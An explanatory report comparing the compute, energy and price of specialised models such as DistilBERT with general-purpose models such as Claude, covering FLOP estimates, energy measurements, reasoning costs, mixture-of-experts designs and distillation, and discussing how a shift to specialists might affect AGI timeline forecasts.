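# General-purpose versus specialised AI: what each costs in compute, and what a shift to specialised systems would do to AGI timelines

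## What is being compared, and why does it bear on AI timelines?

A general-purpose AI model is a single model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. A specialist is a model or program built or adapted for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Both can do much of the same work, often using very different amounts of computation, so handing more work to specialists might substantially reduce the computing power that capable AI needs. This shift might also change the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, because many forecasts of that date depend on how much computing power goes into general models.

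*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) tests several specialised and general-purpose models on judging whether reviews from the film site IMDB are positive or negative. One of the specialised models was DistilBERT, a small language model that reads a text and returns a label. Valdes Gonzalez trained it on 25,000 correctly labelled reviews, after which it could classify film reviews but do little else. One of the general-purpose models was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In late 2025 it was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. It had no special training for the task. It received each review with a written instruction that named the two labels, and it wrote out its verdict.

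Claude got 96.5% of the reviews right and DistilBERT 92.7%, so the small model made about twice as many mistakes. A million reviews would cost an estimated $1,175 with Claude and $12 with DistilBERT. The cost ratio varies widely between tasks, and this one is only an illustration.

Many firms knowingly pay the higher price because replacing the large model takes work. *Poodle* (Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl, 2025), which uses the same kind of job as its running example, lists what a developer has to do: assemble training data, find a suitable small model and fine-tune it, test and deploy the result, and then monitor whether it still works. With a general-purpose model, a paragraph of instructions replaces most of this work. The general-purpose model therefore saves human labour on each new task but uses more computation on every request.

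### From a hand-written program to a general-purpose model

DistilBERT and Claude are two points on a range from specialised to general systems. At the specialised end, a programmer writes the rules. A crude program for sorting reviews might count favourable and unfavourable words from two lists and report which kind is more frequent. It learns nothing and needs almost no computation.

A task-specific network, the next step along, starts with no knowledge and learns only from labelled examples of its one task. DistilBERT is a step further, because its makers first trained it on a large body of general English text. Valdes Gonzalez then fine-tuned it, that is, continued its training on a narrower set of examples. Developers can also fine-tune small language models that write text as well as label it, and these may keep some of their other abilities afterwards. The general-purpose model is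 at the far end, and takes on a new task from an instruction alone.

Where to draw the line on this range is partly a matter of convention. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (European Commission, *Article 3*), which leaves room for argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives chess playing and the ranking of search results as examples of narrow AI. It classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Under the definition at the head of this section, AlphaFold 3 is specialised, since all those tasks belong to one area of biology. Neither usage is wrong, but whether a claim about "specialised AI" is true can depend on how systems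 like AlphaFold are classified.

The distinction between a model and a product is also blurry. Bengio and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with other software. A general-purpose product may therefore already contain specialised models.

### Training, inference and three measures of cost

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them using examples. Most of the computation for training a large general-purpose model goes into pre-training, in which the model is trained on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then adapts it for use. Inference happens each time someone runs the finished model to get an output.

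The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers as a computer stores them. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token at inference. Training takes about 6*N* FLOP per token, because the computer must also work out how each parameter should change.

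A small classifier with 100 million parameters therefore needs about 60 billion FLOP to judge a review of 300 tokens. One training pass over 25,000 such reviews takes about as much computation as judging 75,000 of them. If *T* is the compute for training and *c* the compute for one request, the total after *n* requests is

*T* + *n* × *c*

and a specialist with a small *c* is worth building only if *n* is large enough to pay back its *T*.

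What to include in *T* depends on whose costs are being counted. Strassenburg and colleagues allow $4 of rented chip time for finding and fine-tuning a small replacement model for review-sorting, whereas Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the $4 leaves out the general pre-training that someone else had already paid for, and the small model learns from labels that the large model produced. *Which Model Shall I Choose?* (2023) counts both pre-training and fine-tuning as training cost for models of this sort. That seems right for estimating society's total use of compute, but a firm that downloads the small model for free can reasonably ignore the pre-training.

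Energy, which is power multiplied by time, is a second measure, and it follows compute only loosely. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 8B drew about 572 watts for 37 seconds on one classification job, using 5.86 watt-hours. Phi 3.5 Mini has less than half as many parameters but used almost as much energy, 5.74 watt-hours, because it drew less power but ran for longer. Energy use also depends on the task, so a specialised model does not necessarily use little electricity. *Power Hungry Processing* (2023) reports an average of 0.002 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 requests for models dedicated to text classification and 2.9 kilowatt-hours for those that generate images.

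Price is the third measure and the least directly related to the physical work of computing. The two prices in the film-review example were calculated differently. For Claude, Valdes Gonzalez multiplied the average of 367 input tokens and 5 output tokens by Anthropic's list prices of $3 and $15 per million. The result is what a customer pays, including whatever margin or discount the seller has chosen. The DistilBERT price is the cost of renting a small cloud machine for the 0.23 seconds that a typical request took, assuming the machine stays busy. The resulting figures, $1,175 for Claude and $12 for DistilBERT, are fair for a buyer comparing bills, but they do not show that Claude performed about a hundred times as many operations. List prices can also change while the number of operations stays the same.

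Forecasts of AGI mostly use compute as their measure. Energy is the right measure for a question about electricity grids, and price is the right one for a firm's budget.

### AGI, timelines and the role of compute

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. A forecast has to specify that level because "AGI" has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead bases its definition on the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals commonly have, and excludes specialised know-how of economic value. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via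 Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) distinguish definitions that require a system to be able to *do* the tasks out of the box from those that require it to be able to *learn* them.

Whether specialised systems could count as AGI depends on this last distinction. If AGI means being able to do a very long list of tasks, a large enough collection of narrow systems could come close to qualifying. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats that as a weakness of the definition, since such a collection might still lack whatever the definition was meant to capture. A collection of fixed specialists does not qualify if AGI means picking up an unfamiliar task quickly, however many tasks the collection covers.

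Forecast dates also depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that the machines be put to use across the economy.

Compute is central to many of these forecasts because it is one of the few inputs that forecasters can measure and project. Performance has tended to rise with training compute in a fairly regular way, and researchers call the fitted relationships scaling laws. The supply of compute depends on the price and speed of chips and on how much companies invest, both of which are recorded. Sarma and colleagues think these inputs have real predictive value, though they consider the forecasting methods as a whole immature.

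A simple forecast of this type works as follows. Let *C* be the physical compute available for training the most capable general models in a given year, and let *A* be the gain from better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Their product is called effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*

The forecaster estimates how much effective compute AGI would take, projects *C* and *A* forward, and finds the year in which *E* reaches that threshold. The threshold is by far the least certain of the three numbers. Extra computation at the time of use now also contributes more to capability than it once did, so a forecast that counts only training compute misses part of what drives progress.

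Still, the equation helps separate the ways a shift to specialised systems could affect the date of AGI. The shift could change *C* by drawing chips and money away from general models or by freeing some up for them. It could change *A* if researchers work on specialised systems instead of improving general methods, or if that work yields methods that carry over to general models. It could also change the threshold if specialised systems can supply part of what a general model would otherwise have to learn.

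### The cost claim and the delay claim

The *cost claim* is that specialists would substantially cut the compute needed for capable AI. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of it in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, arguing that small expert models working together need vastly less energy for training and inference than one giant model. The claim can be about the compute for a single task or about total compute, and the two are easy to confuse. A specialist may do a given job with a hundredth of the compute while the world's total barely changes, because such jobs were a small part of the total or because people ask for far more of them once each takes less compute.

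The *delay claim* is that a shift of money and research towards specialists would postpone AGI. This does not follow from the cost claim. Even if specialists need less compute and AGI needs a lot, a world of specialists is not necessarily further from AGI, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, and uses 60 to serve its customers and 40 to train its next general model. Half of the serving compute, 30 units, goes to routine tasks that specialised models could do with a tenth as much. The company switches those tasks to specialised models, which need only 3 units. The claim that specialised models use less compute is true for this company, and 27 units are now free.

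If the company puts the 27 units it saves on routine tasks into training, its next general model gets 67 units instead of 40, and AGI probably comes sooner. If it gives up the spare capacity and passes the saving on to customers, training stays at 40 units and the date need not change. But the success of the specialised systems might also persuade investors that there is more money in them, and the company might spend half of its training budget on building more. The general model then gets 20 units, and the claim that specialised systems delay AGI looks plausible. The saving is the same in all three cases, so measuring the specialised systems' efficiency is not enough to predict their effect on AGI timelines, which also depends on how people use the money and chips.

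A shift to specialised systems could also delay AGI without saving any compute. Training thousands of specialised systems might take as much compute in total as training the general models they replace. Investors might still back them, and general research would then lose its funding.

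## Why does a general-purpose model cost more per task, and by how much?

The cost of a request follows from the figure of about 2*N* FLOP per token. If a model reads *r* tokens and writes *w* tokens, the request takes about

*c* = 2 × *N* × (*r* + *w*)

operations. Here *N* covers only the active parameters, the ones that the model uses for a given token. In a mixture of experts, a network that activates only a few of its sub-networks for each token, these can be a small part of the whole. DeepSeek R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time, as Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026) note in *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*. The formula leaves out some work, mainly the comparison of each token with the tokens before it. That work becomes expensive in very long texts but hardly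 matters for a film review.

In this example, a specialised model and a general-purpose model each classify a 100-token review. The specialised model is a classifier with 110 million parameters, about the size of BERT. It reads the review and returns a label without writing any text. The general-purpose model has 50 billion active parameters. It reads the review and 50 tokens of instructions, then writes a one-token label. In a second version, it first writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text that leads up to the answer and takes as much compute per token as any other output.

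| | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Relative to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 110 million | 100 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| General-purpose model, direct answer | 50 billion | 151 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | about 690 |
| General-purpose model, with reasoning | 50 billion | 1,151 | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | about 5,200 |

The 5,200-fold gap is the product of three factors: about 455 from model size, about 1.5 from the longer input and the one-word verdict together, and about 7.6 from reasoning. Without reasoning, nearly the whole gap comes from size. Writing the verdict adds less than 1% to the general model's compute.

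The size factor is also the least certain, because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, so fifty billion is an assumption. Using the 22 billion active parameters of Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, would lower the 690 to about 300, and using 200 billion would raise it to about 2,700.

Instructions increase the token count by a larger factor when the input is short. SST-2, a dataset of phrases from film reviews, has inputs of about 28 tokens. When Valdes Gonzalez gave these phrases to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average request was 84 tokens, or 175 when he added a few labelled examples to the instructions. Most of each request was the same text every time. A fine-tuned classifier doesn't need that text because it learned the task during training.

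The formula probably gives too low a figure for reasoning. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for each new token. This extra work is probably part of the reason Anthropic charged five times as much for a token Claude wrote as for one it read.

By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the classifier takes little compute. One training pass over 25,000 reviews of 100 tokens, at 6*N* FLOP per token, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, as much as the general model would use to process about 110 reviews. Valdes Gonzalez trained his classifiers for up to four passes, which here would equal about 440 reviews. A firm that has labelled data and a free pre-trained model to start from would save that much compute within the first few hundred requests.

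### Energy measurements from 2023

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell measured energy instead of counting operations. Their *Power Hungry Processing*, released as a preprint in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024, covers 88 models, 10 tasks and 30 datasets. For each task, they chose the eight suitable specialised models with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The other eight models were general-purpose by the standards of the time, four from the Flan-T5 family and four from the BLOOMz family, with between 222 million and 11 billion parameters. The researchers tested these eight on three of the tasks: text classification, summarisation and extractive question answering, in which the model picks the answer out of a given passage.

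Each model processed 1,000 inputs from each dataset, ten times over, on a server with Nvidia A100 chips. The inputs went in one at a time, whereas commercial services usually batch them, so that a chip processes many requests together. Software recorded the electricity used and converted it into carbon emissions. All runs were in the same data-centre region, so a ratio of emissions can be used as a ratio of energy.

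| Task | Specialised models (g CO₂ per 1,000 queries) | General-purpose models (g CO₂ per 1,000 queries) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.32 (a multilingual BERT) | 4.67 (BLOOMz-7B) | 15 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.3 (the most efficient) | 10 | 33 |
| Summarisation | 4–10 | 20–30 | 2 to 7.5 |

Luccioni and colleagues' abstract describes general-purpose models as "orders of magnitude more expensive than task-specific systems for a variety of tasks". The ratios in the table reach at most one and a half orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. The abstract adds that the gap persists between models of equal size, but it is smaller there. A large BERT model fine-tuned for question answering emitted 0.70 g per 1,000 queries, while the smallest Flan-T5 and BLOOMz models, which are of broadly similar size, emitted about 2.35 g, or 3.4 times as much. The study also found a gap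 of more than a thousandfold between classifying text and generating images, but that gap is between specialised models.

Summarisation has the smallest ratio because a specialised summariser has to write a summary, just as a general-purpose model does, so its main advantage is its smaller size. The summarisers in the study had at most 600 million parameters. A specialised classifier is also small, but it saves further compute by needing no instructions and writing nothing. The same difference applies well beyond this study. Output length also had a large effect among the specialised models. Those that generated ten tokens used on average 15 times as much energy as those that filled in a single missing word, though the two groups consisted of different models.

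None of the three ratios compares models of equal accuracy. The BERT model behind the 0.32 g figure correctly labelled 75% of SST-2, 85% of the IMDB reviews and 73% of a third set of film reviews, compared with 94%, 98% and 95% for BLOOMz-7B. The general-purpose models also had higher average accuracy across text classification. Much of this gap is probably due to the choice of specialised models, since Luccioni and colleagues used popular ones without further training, and several had been trained to judge sentiment from tweets.

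The problem is worse for the science questions. The specialised models answered between 44% and 48% of them correctly, the Flan-T5 models between 53% and 72%, and the BLOOMz models between 92% and 97%. The largest ratio in the table therefore compares specialised models that failed more than half the time with general-purpose models that, in the case of BLOOMz, rarely failed. The order reversed on SQuAD v2, whose questions were closer to the specialists' training data. There the specialists scored 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the general-purpose models scored 0.21 to 0.50. A specialist's efficiency is useful only on data that resemble its training data.

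### Why the measured gaps are smaller than the operation counts

BLOOMz-7B has about 64 times as many parameters as the classifier in the worked example. Even ignoring the extra tokens for instructions, the formula predicts a roughly 64-fold gap between two such models, but the measured gap for sentiment was 15-fold.

The BLOOMz family gives a good idea of where the difference went. The model with 7 billion parameters is 12.5 times the size of the smallest one, with 560 million, but it used only 1.9 times the energy: 104 watt-hours per 1,000 queries against 54. All four BLOOMz measurements lie very close to a straight line,

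energy = 50 + 7.8 × (parameters in billions)

in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. The second term grows in proportion to size, as the operation count says it should. The first term does not depend on size at all, and it makes up more than nine-tenths of the smallest model's energy and nearly half of the largest one's. Four points averaged over three tasks are thin evidence for an exact split, and the Flan-T5 models do not fit a line nearly as well. Still, a large fixed cost would explain why energy rose so much more slowly than size.

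Several kinds of overhead could have shrunk the small classifier's measured advantage. The server held eight chips, and although each model ran on only one, the measurements include the idle power of the other seven. Software also takes some time to set up each step, however small the model. And a chip that works on one short text at a time leaves most of its capacity unused while still drawing power. This overhead makes up a larger share of the total for a small classifier, because its arithmetic takes hardly any energy.

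The arithmetic matters more in very large models. Luccioni and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of about 4 watt-hours per query for the original BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. That is 40 times the energy BLOOMz-7B used, for 25 times the parameters, although the BLOOM figure includes the overhead of running an online service.

Batching spreads the fixed energy use over many users. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study on Microsoft's research pages, estimates that a frontier-scale model in a large, well-run service uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. It finds that prominent public figures based on other conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that Google estimates 0.24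 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Gemini. Both companies sell AI services and have an interest in low numbers, but their figures are close. If they are right, a frontier model uses about three times as much energy to answer a typical question as the much smaller BLOOMz-7B used in 2023 to write a few words.

The ratio can therefore rise or fall depending on how busy the machines are. When both models run on busy servers, the fixed overhead mostly disappears and the ratio should be close to that of their operation counts. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip design, cites a 2025 estimate by Belcak and colleagues that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times the latency, energy and compute of serving one with 7 billion. The estimate is consistent with that expectation, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters.

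But many firms that run their own classifier will not keep it busy. Suppose a machine draws 50 watts around the clock, or 1,200 watt-hours a day, and classifies only 1,000 reviews a day. Each review then takes 1.2 watt-hours, about four times as much as the median query to a frontier model. The classifier still performs far fewer operations, but the firm would use less electricity if it shut the machine down and sent its reviews to the large model. To save electricity, a specialised model must either handle many tasks or share its machine with other jobs.

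### What reasoning adds

The worked example assumed 1,000 reasoning tokens. AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, measures how much energy reasoning uses in practice. For the second version of its results, in December 2025, the researchers ran 40 open models on the same hardware with the same 1,000 prompts, which ranged from questions about the Super Bowl to hard mathematics. Metz and Bass report that models that reasoned used on average about 30 times as much energy as models that could not reason or had reasoning switched off.

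Some press reports give a figure of 100. The 4 December version of Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) uses it, but the text Fortune published a day later has 30 in the same sentence. The later number looks like a correction, so it is safer to use.

Individual models vary widely around either average. A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek R1 used 50 watt-hours for the 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 with it on, a factor of about 150. For one of Microsoft's Phi 4 models, the figures were 18 and 9,462, a factor of more than 500. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 5,313 watt-hours on its low reasoning setting and 8,504 on its high one, a factor of only 1.6, but both settings involve reasoning.

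Most of the increase comes from the extra text that the models write. In the review example, a factor of 30 would correspond to about 4,400 reasoning tokens. The study on Microsoft's research pages also estimates that long reasoning raises energy per query more than tenfold, partly because a server can handle fewer long requests at once, so each request accounts for more of the server's fixed energy use. Counting operations does not capture this effect.

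Two features of the method limit what can be concluded from the factor of 30. According to the project's documentation, its standard test runs one prompt at a time on Nvidia H100 chips and counts only the energy those chips use. This makes the absolute figures a poor guide to commercial services, which batch their requests and also power other processors, networks and cooling. The test also does not score the answers. Some of the extra energy surely helped the models solve problems they would otherwise have got wrong, and some went on simple questions, such as who won the Super Bowl.

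A study by the researcher Dauner that did score the answers suggests that the extra text does not always improve accuracy enough to justify the added emissions. Science News reports in *How much energy does your AI prompt use* that the standard model Qwen 2.5 was about as accurate as the reasoning model Cogito 70B and caused less than a third of the emissions.

An estimate of the extra compute that generality requires should include reasoning only where the general-purpose model needs it to reach the required accuracy. Many models let the user turn reasoning down or off, and Claude sorted the film reviews accurately with hardly any output. For a task like this, the 690 in the worked example is therefore a better estimate than the 5,200. A hard mathematical problem may require reasoning, but a small classifier could not solve that problem with any amount of compute.

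### Comparisons at equal accuracy

The fairest test compares a specialist with a frontier model that does the job equally well. Valdes Gonzalez's results for SST-2 come very close to this. A fine-tuned BERT labelled 94.5% of the phrases correctly, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when its instructions included a few examples. A million requests would cost $7.79 with BERT and $599.67 with Claude, 77 times as much. Without the examples, Claude's cost would fall to $326.67 and its accuracy to 91.8%.

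These are prices, and the number of operations may differ by much more. If Claude had 50 billion active parameters, the formula would give about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP for its 180 tokens per request. BERT would need about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP for a phrase of 28 tokens, roughly 2,900 times fewer. Each of Claude's operations would then be nearly 40 times cheaper than each of BERT's. This is plausible because BERT ran on two ordinary processors and its price includes the time each request spent in transit, while Anthropic can spread its costs over many customers and use chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. The energy ratio is harder to infer, because ordinary processors use more energy per operation than AI chips do.

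On two other datasets the specialists were both cheaper and more accurate. In sorting news articles into four topics, the best fine-tuned model scored 94.6 out of 100, while the best general-purpose model, Claude without examples, scored 91.4. In assigning encyclopedia entries to 14 categories, the scores were 99.4 and 98.8. The specialists cost $6 to $11 per million requests, and the general-purpose models cost $276 to $2,702, depending on the model and whether it received examples. More examples did not close the accuracy gap, and they made Claude slightly worse on the news articles. Valdes Gonzalez attributes the gap to a mismatch between prompting and fixed topic boundaries. Whether an article about a technology company's profits belongs under business or technology is partly a convention of the dataset, which a model can learn much more easily from 120,000 labelled articles than from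 a short instruction.

The same point probably applies to a comparison with newer frontier models. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) compares five fine-tuned small language models with frontier models on relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a text are related, such as a person and their employer. The models are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true relations that a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. On general texts, the best model with fewer than a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged 0.83, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

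The frontier models were at a disadvantage because they received only a minimal instruction and no examples, so Christou and Tsoumakas do not conclude that small models are inherently better at the task. They credit the training rather than the small model's design, because RoBERTa, an older kind of classifier, also beat both frontier models after training on the same sort of data. A frontier model with well-chosen examples might catch up, but it would then have to read more tokens for every request. Compared with a model with 50 billion active parameters, the half-billion-parameter model would use a hundredth of the compute per token, before counting the extra tokens for examples. The actual factor is unknown because OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of their models.

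Garg and colleagues report emissions ratios of up to 13,000. They fine-tuned models with at most 250 million parameters for six tasks and compared them with three open general-purpose models. The highest ratio comes from classifying Yelp reviews, where ELECTRA, a 14-million-parameter model, emitted 0.0001 g of CO₂ per query and DeepSeek R1 emitted 1.37 g. However, they measured only the ELECTRA figure. For the general-purpose models, they started from an estimate of 4.32 g for a query to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, assumed that the query had 100 tokens, and scaled the result by active parameters and tokens. This is effectively an operation count converted to grams of CO₂, and the starting estimate was high. Even if the electricity came from gas turbines, which emit about 400 g per kilowatt-hour, 1.37 g would correspond to 3.4 watt-hours, 11 times the median of 0.31 watt-hours for a frontier-scale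 model in a well-run service.

The measured emissions are no more reliable. Two of the small models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, got 95% and 96% of the Yelp reviews right, but their recorded emissions were 0.0008 g and 0.0696 g. The models differ in size by a quarter, which cannot explain an 87-fold difference in emissions. Qwen3 was about as accurate as the small models, at 94%, and its estimated emissions of 0.82 g were 12 times DistilRoBERTa's or 8,200 times ELECTRA's. Because the ratio varies so much with the choice of small model, it provides very little evidence of how much a specialised model saves.

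The accuracy results are more useful, because they show where such a ratio makes sense. Garg and colleagues count four of the six tasks as ones where the small models kept up. One of these is writing short stories, which they judged partly by resemblance to a reference text, a measure that hardly separates any of the models. The small models clearly failed at the other two tasks, multi-step reasoning and writing working Python functions. On the Python task, the best of them solved 13% of the problems, while DeepSeek R1 solved 66%. These specialists cannot save compute on tasks they cannot do, though a larger specialist might be able to do them.

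Measuring the energy ratio at equal accuracy would require running a fine-tuned model and a closed frontier model under the same conditions. Public leaderboards do not yet provide this comparison. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) names only models that anyone can download as additions to its leaderboard, such as GPT OSS, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1. AI Energy Score lets developers of closed models run its test in a sealed software container without revealing anything about the model beyond the results, but all 40 models in the December 2025 results were open.

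## How much of the gap can general-purpose models close themselves?

In the worked example, a general-purpose model needed about 690 times as much compute as a small classifier to classify a film review, and about 5,200 times as much if it reasoned first. Developers can lower both ratios without making the model less general. They can design the network so each token uses only part of it, train a smaller model to imitate the large one, limit how much the model writes, or let it pass calculations to ordinary software. None of these methods brings the ratio for film reviews close to 1 unless the general-purpose model passes the reviews to the classifier.

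### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces part of each layer with many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and adds a small gate that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard version. The gate multiplies the token's internal representation by a learned matrix, which gives each expert *i* a score *hᵢ*. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

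*gᵢ* = exp(*hᵢ*) / (exp(*h*₁) + exp(*h*₂) + …)

The layer runs only the experts with the largest shares and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share. With four experts scored 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A layer that keeps two experts outputs 0.64 × *E*₁ + 0.24 × *E*₂ and doesn't run the other two.

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters. It uses 52 billion of them, or 5%, for each token, according to Mistral (2026). At the preview, Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gave a range of 49 to 52 billion, or 4.7% to 5%. The model runs each token through 4 of its 128 experts, plus a shared expert that always runs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

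Four of 128 experts is only 3%, but Large 4 uses 52 billion of its 1,050 billion parameters for each token, or about 5%, so some of the network must be active all the time. If the experts are equally large, with *e* billion parameters each across all layers, and the rest of the model has *s* billion, then *s* + 128*e* = 1,050 and *s* + 4*e* = 52. This makes *e* about 8 and *s* about 20. With only one expert active, Large 4 would still use about 28 billion parameters per token.

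A dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need 20 times as much compute per token as Large 4. The real saving is probably smaller, because a dense model of the same ability might need fewer parameters. The worked example already includes this saving, since its 50 billion parameters were all active. With 52 billion active parameters, the gap for a direct answer is about 710.

Several other open models use fewer. The scores and costs below come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines several tests.

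| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Index score | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2% | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 44 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 5.6% | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | 39 | $0.27 |
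| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | about 5% | 38 | $1.13 |

GLM-5.3-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as the Large 4 preview but scored higher. On the film review, a model with 18 billion active parameters would reduce the gap to about 250.

### Whether the experts are specialists

Lasy and colleagues tested whether experts specialise by subject, as their name suggests, with one sub-network for medicine and another for French. They studied two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, and used a sparse autoencoder to break each model's internal activity into narrow features that each respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. For every expert in a late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the gate would pick it and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning.

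Experts in both models cover a mix of subjects and specialise only slightly. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6 groups, and an expert that covered only one subject would have all its features in one group.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Developers also usually add a penalty during training to stop the gate overusing a few experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the gate then has to spread each subject over many experts to keep the load even.

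Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that subject specialisation does exist at the level of individual neurons. They ran texts on mathematics, medicine, code and other material through six models, and for each kind of text they picked the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, still well above the roughly 6% expected by chance. The neurons for a subject tend to cluster in certain experts, and the gate sends more of that subject's text to those experts, but they also serve other subjects.

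A hospital therefore can't extract the medical expert from a general-purpose model and delete the rest. Zhou and colleagues instead removed the least important neurons across all experts to try to preserve performance on every subject. With 75% of the neurons left, the six models kept on average 91–98% of their original performance. With 50% left, the models took up 36–43% less memory. The performance figures are for the milder cut, so they don't show that a model can shrink that much and still work as well.

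### The memory that remains

A mixture of experts narrows the gap in arithmetic but not in memory. The gate selects experts again for every token in every layer, so any expert may be needed next and all of them have to stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 needs just over a terabyte, which could hold about 9,500 classifiers of 110 million parameters each.

Compression helps somewhat. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) puts the official 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 at about 610 gigabytes, and Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that Mistral specifies four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips to run it. Volunteers have compressed the model further, to about 300 gigabytes or less. According to Spider's Web, staff at Hugging Face ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. They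 presumably used one of the smaller versions, since the official 4-bit one would not have fitted. Lautier notes that nobody has publicly measured how much quality these smaller versions lose.

If a busy server processes one token from each of 100 users together, and each token is routed to 4 of a layer's 128 experts at random, about 96% of the experts are used. The chips must then read nearly all of the trillion parameters from memory at every step, though one pass through memory serves all 100 users. A dense model with 52 billion parameters would do the same amount of arithmetic while reading about a twentieth as much from memory. Those reads take time and electricity, so a mixture of experts probably saves less energy than its operation count suggests.

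### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student learns to predict those answers one token at a time. For each token, the training program calculates a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. The program then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss. If the developer has access to the teacher's own probabilities, the student can also learn from those, which carry more information than the answers alone. For example, a 60% probability that a review is positive shows that the case is close as well as which label is more likely.

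DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into student models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) describes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions as competitive at reasoning and the R1 students as strong at coding. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of the compute per token, and it needs about an eightieth of the memory. But the largest student is dense, so it uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token and needs nearly twice as much compute per token as R1.

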